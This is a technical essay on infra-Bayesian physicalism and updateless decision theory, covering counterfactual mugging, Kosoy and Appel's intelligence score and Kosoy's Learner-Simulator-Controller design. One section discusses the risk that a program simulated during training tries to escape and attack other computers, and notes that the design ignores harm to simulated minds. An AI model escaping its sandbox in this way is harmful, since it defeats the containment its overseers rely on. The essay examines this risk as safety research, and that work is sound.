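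The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his examples is Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has put $1 million in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. They judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent.

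The 2025 claim is right about the basic form of the supposition. A physicalist agent varies the outputs of G, and everything that depends on those outputs varies too. The revision contrasts this with causal decision theory, which would require definitions of time and cause that physicalism doesn't otherwise need. In the mugging, even the selfish agent from 2021 pays, as Dai recommends. If it pays, its only copy after tails loses $100. After heads, Omega's simulated copy loses $100 and the real one gains $10,000, so the best-off copy gains $10,000. The average is $4,950, compared with zero if it refuses. In the earlier coin example, where the selfish agent refused, the punishment left the real copy worse off than the simulated one.

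Suppose a predictor runs G on the history "saw $1 million" and fills the second of two transparent boxes only if G takes that box alone. The same selfish agent takes both boxes if this choice is the last event in its life.

| G's response to seeing $1 million | Real agent | Simulated agent, by its own history | Best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
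| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

If G takes both boxes, the real agent finds the second box empty. But the predictor's simulated copy has seen $1 million and taken both boxes. Its memory counts as real, because it contains no action that G didn't take. The physicalized loss counts this copy's life at its full value, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 better than taking only the second box.

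The agent's values cause this result, which is strange for a theory that supposedly uses functional decision theory. An agent that followed Yudkowsky and Soares would also take both boxes if it judged outcomes by its best-off copy. If the loss counts only money outside the simulation, the physicalist agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

The fair counterfactual departs from UDT because it can change the agent's choice even when the loss stays the same. Kosoy and Appel say in 2021 that they were tempted to follow UDT but decided against it because of copies with false memories. In the earlier example, an agent using their definition accepted a loss of 3 so that a simulated copy's memory would be true. Under functional decision theory, the agent controls the output of G in the simulation whatever the copy remembers, so it can avoid any loss. The 2025 revision still relies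 on the 2021 definition of a physicalist agent, so it keeps this departure. The revision's claim is best understood as describing the general approach. Apart from the worst-case rule, it would be exact only for agents with naive counterfactuals.

### How updateless an agent should be

People who accept the argument from the mugging still disagree about how far to take it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT works well in well-defined problems that have a high probability in the prior, but "in some senses, does not learn". The urn example shows that a UDT agent can learn in the ordinary sense of responding to evidence. However, the agent can't stop caring about possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

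*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates this by repeating the mugging with a single toss. A week after you pay, Omega returns, makes the same offer, and explains that it is using the same toss. Your prior still gives each result a probability of ½, so the calculation is unchanged and you pay again. After a hundred weeks you have paid $10,000, although you have known since the first week that the coin landed tails. Under the original prior, this policy has an expected value of 100 × $4,950 = $495,000.

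The prior therefore matters a great deal, and it may be a poor guide. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. If its prior sets p at 0.4, the agent will refuse Omega even after Omega has appeared, for the sake of a reward from someone it now knows it won't meet. An unreasonable prior can lead to bad choices under any theory, but a UDT agent never corrects its prior by updating on what it observes.

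Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to allow some correction without full updating. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original 2023 proposal lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects philosophically on how to choose a prior. Seeing that a coin landed tails is neither of these, so the agent would still pay Omega. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* questions whether the choice to pay is a matter of decision theory. It treats the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, which makes paying less counterintuitive.

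Kosoy and Appel's agent is fully updateless in this sense. The weights in its prior never change, and it pays Omega every week. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses may reduce the need for open-mindedness, because they can leave parts of the world undescribed. An event the agent never thought of may already be compatible with one of its hypotheses. But this doesn't help an agent whose prior gives the wrong weights to possibilities it did consider.

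The agent is still as updateless about the coin with fair counterfactuals, because the history in Omega's simulation counts as a real memory, as in the earlier coin example.

This is a problem for the regret bounds that Kosoy and Appel hope to prove. The two results of the toss can be treated as equally likely hypotheses. An agent that knew the coin had landed tails would refuse each week and lose nothing. An agent that knew it had landed heads would adopt the policy of paying after tails, which costs nothing in that universe, and gain $10,000 each week. The average is $5,000 a week. An agent that doesn't know the result in advance can average at most $4,950, by always paying, so its regret grows by at least $50 a week indefinitely. Seeing the coin reveals the true hypothesis immediately and at no cost, but the regret remains because the best policies for the two hypotheses give different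 answers on the same history. A theorem about learning would have to exclude such cases or give up some updatelessness. Kosoy's later design for learning on a trusted computer gives up some updatelessness.

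## Scoring and training a program that refers to itself

So far, the agent has compared policies by keeping its source code G fixed and supposing that G computes each policy π in turn. But a program computes only one policy, G*, and whoever writes the program decides which one. Building a physicalist agent therefore requires a way to measure how good a particular program is, and some assurance that a good program can learn what it needs to know.

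### Physicalist intelligence

Kosoy and Appel score a program by how hard it would be to do equally well by luck. They draw a policy π at random from a baseline distribution ξ and compare its loss with the loss of G*. Their Definition 1.6 gives the *physicalist intelligence* of G as

g(G) = −log₂ Pr[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ)], with π drawn from ξ.

As before, ζ is the prior over hypotheses and L_pol is the loss of a policy, now written with ⌜G⌝ to show that the loss depends on the code. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. It is 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G*, and 0 if every policy does.

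The robot with four moves, two colours of room and two steps has 262,144 policies. If ξ is uniform and only the policy G* has the lowest loss, the score is 18 bits. A single policy can have the lowest loss only with the naive counterfactual. With the fair counterfactual, each policy has the same loss as 4,095 others that differ from it only on histories it would never reach, so the highest possible score is log₂(262,144/4,096) = 6 bits.

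The score depends on how many policies do at least as well as the program, not on how much better they do. A program that misses the lowest possible loss by 0.001 can get the same score as one that misses it by 100.

The text of G affects L_pol in two ways. The loss function may refer to it, and the counterfactual imposes π on the outputs of G and no other program. So two programs that compute the same policy can have different scores. Suppose G and K both output "press" on their only history. Under the prior, a machine certainly runs Alice's program on a hot bath if G outputs "press" and does nothing if G outputs "wait", and nothing physical depends on K. A selfish loss is 1 if the universe doesn't run the agent's code, 0 if it does and the output is "press", and 0.5 if it does and the output is "wait". A loss based on Alice is 0 if the universe runs her program on the bath and 1 otherwise.

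| Code | Loss function | Loss if it outputs "press" | Loss if it outputs "wait" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Selfish | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| K | Selfish | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | Based on Alice | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| K | Based on Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, both programs have the same loss function, so the difference comes entirely from the counterfactual. If we suppose that K presses, G's output is still undetermined, and in the worst case G waits.

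The score compares G* only with other policies that the same text might have computed. Suppose a guard inspects the robot's software and adds 5 to the loss if the software contains a search loop. If G contains one, every policy for G incurs the extra 5, so G's score doesn't change. That seems right for judging how well a program uses its options, but someone deciding which software to install would also need to know about the guard.

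Kosoy thinks a variant of the score could do without a known prior and loss function.

### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI is optimal for its prior by definition. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist agent that is optimal in this way. Its score would have to be infinite, meaning that a random policy would have no chance of doing as well. An uncomputable agent has no score, because the score is defined using the agent's source code and an uncomputable agent has none.

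One could try to extend the definition to *non-uniform* agents, which may use a different program for each length of history, with no single program that generates them all. An ideal agent of this kind would have to satisfy

L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) = min over π of L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ).

This is a fixed-point problem, because G appears on both sides. One can look for the best policy for a given text and then rewrite the text to compute that policy, but the new text may have a different best policy. Suppose there were only two texts, G₁ that outputs a and G₂ that outputs b, with these losses:

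| Text | Loss of policy a | Loss of policy b | What the text outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 1 | 0 | a |
| G₂ | 0 | 1 | b |

Each text computes the wrong policy for itself, and replacing one with the other never helps. A real agent has many more texts to choose from. Kosoy and Appel say that a solution isn't obvious, but they don't prove that none exists.

A computable agent can avoid the circularity by using the brute-force search described earlier, if it accepts a policy whose loss is within a small ε of the minimum. Kosoy and Appel expect that, once the theory covers infinite horizons, this approach can be used to prove that agents can have arbitrarily high finite scores. With a finite horizon and a uniform baseline, scores always have a ceiling, like the robot's 6 bits.

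The proof that scores are unbounded is listed as future work. For it to hold, ε must be small, and random policies must rarely come close to the optimum. If a policy with a baseline probability of 1/1,024 is optimal for G, for example, then G can't score more than 10 bits however thoroughly it searches.

The search is useful for proving that good agents exist, but not for building one. If the robot acted three times instead of twice, it would have 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 histories and 4^73 policies, or about 9 × 10^43. The fair counterfactual reduces this to at most 4^7 = 16,384 cases that can differ in loss. Scoring each case still requires finding the worst case over the bridge transform of every hypothesis.

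### Intelligent agents and their priors

Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior for the baseline as well as for the hypotheses. If G* is n bits long, a random draw from this baseline has a probability of roughly 2^(−n) or more of producing G*'s own policy, and therefore of doing as well as G*. The score of G* therefore can't be much higher than n. For example, an agent with a score of 1,000 bits needs at least about 1,000 bits of code.

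The same bound applies to Cartesian agents. As noted earlier, physicalism is infinitely complex for AIXI because the hypothesis has to contain the agent's source code. A computable Cartesian agent can state the hypothesis, but the hypothesis must include the agent's code, and also the agent's loss function if it allows several copies of the agent.

For a Cartesian agent with a score of 1,000 bits, physicalism would therefore have an initial weight of about 2^(−1000) or less. The agent could overcome this with 1,000 observations that physicalism predicted with certainty and the rival hypotheses gave a probability of ½. In practice, the evidence would come much more slowly, because ordinary physics with a good bridge rule makes nearly the same predictions.

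As the translation of Cartesian problems showed, an intelligent physicalist gives dualism a similarly low weight. Neither kind of agent is likely to switch views quickly, so the designer is responsible for choosing the framework.

This argument may not carry over to agents with limited computing power. Kosoy and Appel note that the shortest description of such an agent need not be long, even if the agent is intelligent. They suspect a similar penalty would come from the number of environment states needed to translate physicalism into Cartesian terms. Testing this might require knowing how hard the bridge transform is to compute, which nobody has worked out.

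### What a learning guarantee would say

A high score means that G* does well according to the agent's prior, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well in its actual universe. A regret bound is meant to provide that guarantee.

Suppose an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, whose average losses are 0.3 and 0.5, without knowing which is which. If it always pulls the worse lever, its regret is 0.2 per pull, or 200 after 1,000 pulls. A typical regret bound grows with the square root of the number of pulls, N. If the bound were 2√N, regret would be at most 63 after 1,000 pulls and 2,000 after a million. The bound per pull would fall from 0.063 to 0.002, so the agent would eventually do almost as well as if it had known the better lever from the start.

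No such bound exists for physicalist agents. One difficulty is that their loss applies to a complete pair (y, α), which has no rounds to average over. Another is that a mistake may be permanent. If one of the levers destroys the laboratory and nothing distinguishes the levers beforehand, no agent can learn which one it is without risking high regret.

Kosoy and Appel would start with a case where an experiment reveals the true hypothesis and adds little to the loss. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the best policy for each has a loss of 0.1 if that hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. An agent that guesses has an average loss of 0.5 and a regret of 0.4. If the experiment adds 0.02 to the loss, an agent that runs it first can reach a loss of 0.12 and a regret of 0.02. Roughly stated, the theorem would be that the regret is no more than the loss the experiment adds. The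 theorem would also need a condition on copies with false observations, as the coin-and-cups example showed.

They also suggest looking for physicalist versions of the simple environments used in reinforcement learning theory, such as a chain of states in which the next state depends partly on the outputs of programs. In the year after publication, though, Kosoy worked mostly on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian versions of the multi-armed bandit problem, which don't involve the agent's code.

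According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, regret bounds are essential for proving that an agent is safe and aligned. An agent might even be defined as an algorithm for which some regret bound holds. By that definition, the theory doesn't yet show that the programs it describes are agents.

### A Learner, a Simulator and a Controller

In Kosoy's later design, the agent learns only about mathematics, on a trusted computer, before it deals with the outside world. Three programs share the work:

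| Program | What it receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The length τ of the training phase, and its exchange with the Simulator so far | Probabilities for its next command to the Simulator and the next symbol of a program for the Controller |
| Simulator | The Learner's commands so far | A report on the computations it was told to run |
| Controller | The program written by the Learner, and observations of the outside world | An action in the outside world |

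The Learner is the part that designers would have to invent. It gets its own source code by quining, as G did. The Simulator and the Controller are general-purpose computers. Kosoy describes the Simulator's computations as "thought experiments" or rough simulations of possible plans.

The agent's history has two phases. During training, the Learner and the Simulator exchange commands and reports for τ steps, and the Learner writes a program τ symbols long. During deployment, the Controller runs this program, which chooses all the agent's actions in the outside world.

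Suppose the agent will have to find a coin that is under the left cup exactly when the primality test P outputs 1. The Learner has the Simulator run P. If τ is large enough for P to finish, the Simulator returns 1, and the Learner writes a program that takes the left cup. If τ is too small, the Learner has to write a program without P's output.

Now suppose the agent's prior also gives a probability of 0.1 to an alarm under the left cup. No computation can reveal whether this cup has one. The Learner can only work out which plan has the lowest expected loss given the 0.1, perhaps one that looks for a wire before touching the cup. Kosoy says that an agent that learns enough mathematics will come close to the best plan given its prior about physics. The Learner never tests that prior, so the plan may be poor if the prior is wrong.

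### Coherent beliefs about mathematics and physics

The design separates beliefs that the agent can learn from beliefs that it can't. Each hypothesis Θ is now an ultradistribution over Γ alone, so it concerns only the outputs of programs. A fixed prior gives beliefs about the manifest facts α for each computational universe y. (Kosoy writes this prior as ξ, but Ψ avoids confusion with the baseline above.) The two have to meet three conditions:

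1. Under Ψ(y), every possible α contains y.
2. If a contribution belongs to Ψ(y), the part of it on sets α that contain another universe y′ belongs to Ψ(y′).
3. Take any contribution in Θ and attach sets α to it according to Ψ. If we then replace each y with any other universe and delete the cases where the new one lies outside α, the remaining belief about mathematics must still be in Θ.

Suppose there are two computational universes, 1 and 2. If universe 1 is correct, Ψ assigns probability 0.3 to α = {1, 2}, where nothing physical depends on which universe is correct, and 0.7 to α = {1}. By condition 2, Ψ must also allow a mass of 0.3 on {1, 2} if universe 2 is correct. By condition 3, a hypothesis that contains certainty in universe 1 must also contain the contribution (0, 0.3), which puts a mass of 0.3 on universe 2. The agent can therefore be certain of a mathematical fact only to the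 extent that something physical depends on it. This is the rule about 7 × 9 from the 2025 revision, divided between two kinds of belief.

Kosoy states without proof that any prior that meets condition 1 has a unique smallest extension that meets condition 2, and that any belief about mathematics can then be extended in the same way to meet condition 3.

Kosoy also gives an example of what a suitable prior about physics might look like, which the 2021 theory left undefined. A randomly chosen program can look up outputs in two computational universes, the correct one y and another one y′, and must decide whether y′ belongs to α. It may exclude y′ from α only if it has found a program whose outputs in y and y′ differ. It also reads two tapes, one of random bits for ordinary probability and one of "ambiguous" bits for Knightian uncertainty. Shorter programs would presumably have more weight,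 as in the standard simplicity prior.

She also assumes that every hypothesis can be divided into a belief about mathematics and a prior about physics, but leaves open whether the theory should keep this assumption.

### Ignoring the side effects of learning

To evaluate the Learner's behaviour at training length τ, the agent supposes that the Learner follows some policy π. It keeps the computational universes in which the three programs together act on the outside world as they would if the Learner followed π. The Learner may send different commands to the Simulator in these universes, as long as the resulting actions are the same. For shorter training lengths, the supposition also fixes what the Learner itself does. Kosoy treats that behaviour as known and says that knowing it doesn't interfere with learning.

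Two policies that lead to the same actions therefore have the same loss, even if one simulates a thousand people in detail and the other does simple arithmetic. This is deliberate, because running a computation can matter in itself in the physicalist theory, so an experiment might be bad because of what happens inside it. If each simulation added 0.01 to the loss, a thousand of them would add 10, and a careful agent might never run enough to learn anything. The heat computers produce and the electricity they use could matter too.

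Considering all three programs together also restricts π to copies of the Learner connected to a working Simulator and Controller. The connection to the Controller ensures that the symbols for actions and observations refer to the outside world.

Ignoring side effects is risky because a simulated plan could contain a program that tries to escape. Kosoy replies that nothing inside the Simulator observes the outside world during training, so such a program is unlikely to learn how to attack other computers. During deployment, the harm would come from the program that the Controller runs, and the loss accounts for that program. She adds that designers could give the agent actions for making itself safer, though this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

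This reply doesn't help a simulated person who suffers during training. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts the same drawback in a footnote, which suggests that a physicalist agent might have to disregard harm to simulated minds on one trusted computer in order to learn. Both proposals preserve the agent's ability to learn by leaving out a harm that the original loss function could represent.

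### The learning condition

A *metapolicy* gives the Learner a policy for every training length. Kosoy requires a good metapolicy to satisfy, for each hypothesis Θ,

sum over τ < N of ℓ(τ) ≤ sum over τ < N of [ℓ_best(τ) + e(τ) × ε(Θ, N)].

Here ℓ(τ) is the metapolicy's loss at training length τ, adjusted for randomness as described below, and ℓ_best(τ) is the lowest loss any policy could have at that length under Θ. The term e(τ) is the highest probability that a copy of the agent exists, and ε is a regret bound that shrinks to zero as N grows. Losses lie between 0 and 1.

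The condition compares policies separately at each training length, so the Learner never accepts a higher loss at one length to get a lower loss at a longer one. Kosoy chose this to avoid irreversible mistakes in the amount of computing time.

Suppose e(τ) is always 0.2. If ε is 0.05 for N = 100, the total regret can be at most 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, or 0.01 on average. If ε falls to 0.005 for N = 10,000, the bound on the total rises to 10, but the bound on the average falls to 0.001.

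The factor e(τ) prevents the agent from neglecting universes in which it is unlikely to exist. If a copy exists with probability 0.01, the worst possible behaviour can add only about 0.01 to the expected loss. Without the factor, a regret bound of 0.05 would therefore allow the agent to do anything. With the factor, the permitted regret is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is about 5 per cent of the loss the agent could add.

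Kosoy expects ε to depend on how complex Θ is and how much computing power is needed to test it. She assumes that the Simulator can run any program and that any program that halts will finish quickly if τ is large enough, but she doesn't spell out what this requires of the hypotheses. The agent doesn't have to learn about programs that never halt. A hypothesis that gives a time limit for such a program is false, and one that gives no limit is infinitely hard to learn.

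Kosoy gives no algorithm for a Learner that meets the condition, and no proof that one exists.

### Randomized choices

The Learner outputs probabilities because random sampling is often necessary for efficient learning. Suppose it has to estimate how often a plan fails across 1,000 simulated situations, but only has time to run 20. If it always picks the same 20, the worst case under its hypothesis could be that the plan works in those and fails in the other 980. If it picks 20 at random and the plan fails in half of the 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about one in a million.

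Random choices create a new problem when there are many copies of the agent. Suppose the Learner leads to a harmful action with probability 0.001. With one copy, the expected harm is small. With 10,000 copies that choose independently, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 0.99995. If the loss is 1 whenever any copy does so, the policy's expected loss is close to the maximum, and the Learner can't safely use a method with even a small probability of error.

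Kosoy therefore uses a more forgiving measure. It compares the Learner's actual policy with every other policy π and takes the lowest value of

(expected loss of π) + (total variation distance between π and the actual policy).

The distance is the same one used earlier for the unreliable lamp. Here it is applied to the Learner's whole exchange with the Simulator, using the Simulator responses that make it largest. In this example, a policy that never takes the harmful action has a loss of 0 and a distance of 0.001 from the actual policy, so the actual policy gets a loss of 0.001 instead of 0.99995. Small errors still add up, so if the Learner made 100 choices with the same error probability, the distance would be about 0.095.

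The measure makes learning possible by assigning a low loss to something that is almost certain to go wrong. That is reasonable for judging whether the Learner has learned the right policy. But if a single copy's mistake would be a disaster, an agent could satisfy the learning condition even when disaster was nearly certain, so the condition alone isn't a safety guarantee.

A predictor may also respond to the agent's probabilities. In Newcomb's Problem, Omega might put money in a box with a probability that rises smoothly with the agent's probability of taking only that box. Kosoy suspects that if a small change in the agent's policy never causes more than a proportional change in Omega's, then after enough repetitions the agent's behaviour will approach what functional decision theory recommends. An Omega that fills the box only if the agent's probability is exactly 1 breaks this condition.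 An agent with a probability of 0.999 would find the box empty, even though it would be nearly perfect by the forgiving measure.

### Giving up some updatelessness

A fully updateless agent would count every consequence of its policy, including the side effects of its computations and the effects of its exact probabilities. Kosoy acknowledges that the design departs from this. She defends it with a principle Eliezer Yudkowsky used to answer an objection about predictors who reward irrational agents, which is that a decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not how. Kosoy argues that an agent should likewise be judged by its decisions, not by its internal computations or exact probabilities.

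The principle works well for deciding which problems are a fair test of a decision theory. It is less convincing as a reason for an agent to ignore real consequences, since the agent may face problems that aren't fair. The stronger argument is the practical one that an agent can't experiment freely if it has to count every side effect.

The departure does help with the repeated mugging when Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. As τ grows, the Learner has time to calculate more digits. If Omega keeps using the same digit, the learning condition requires the average regret to go to zero, so the agent must stop paying once it can work out that the digit is odd. If Omega uses a new digit each time, one that is still too hard to calculate, the agent can learn only that such digits are odd about half the time, so paying is the better policy.

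Kosoy says that her agent would behave in these two ways, and that this arguably resolves the conflict Demski noticed between updatelessness and learning. She hasn't proved this, and the claim depends on a suitable definition of a "new" digit. She leaves the exact conditions to future research.

### What experiments have tested

There appear to be no experiments on physicalist agents. The closest work is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), which presents what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Its agents are Cartesian. They choose actions and receive rewards from a separate environment, with no bridge transform and no reference to their own code. The experiments therefore test the worst-case rule and the handling of Knightian uncertainty, but not how an agent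 finds itself in the world.

Without Knightian uncertainty, the agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent on four pairs of levers. In another test, the agent knew only that the first lever's chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change at every step. It always pulled the second lever, whose lowest possible chance of a reward is higher. Its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first. But it would never switch, however often the first lever gave more reward, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of pulls. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

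The test closest to physicalism was a version of Newcomb's Problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor is right with probability q, the expected value in dollars is 10q for taking one box and 11 − 10q for taking both. The agent correctly took one box when q was above 0.55 and both when it was below. It had nothing to learn, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The program passed the agent's policy directly to the predictor, so the agent never had to discover that anything in its environment depended on its code.

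The infra-Bayesian agent did have to learn in the last experiment. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and in "risky" worlds the better lever sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world was risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it had a median regret of 9.6 and incurred the large loss in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent of worlds to be risky had a median regret of 609.6 and incurred the loss in 65 per cent of runs. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.
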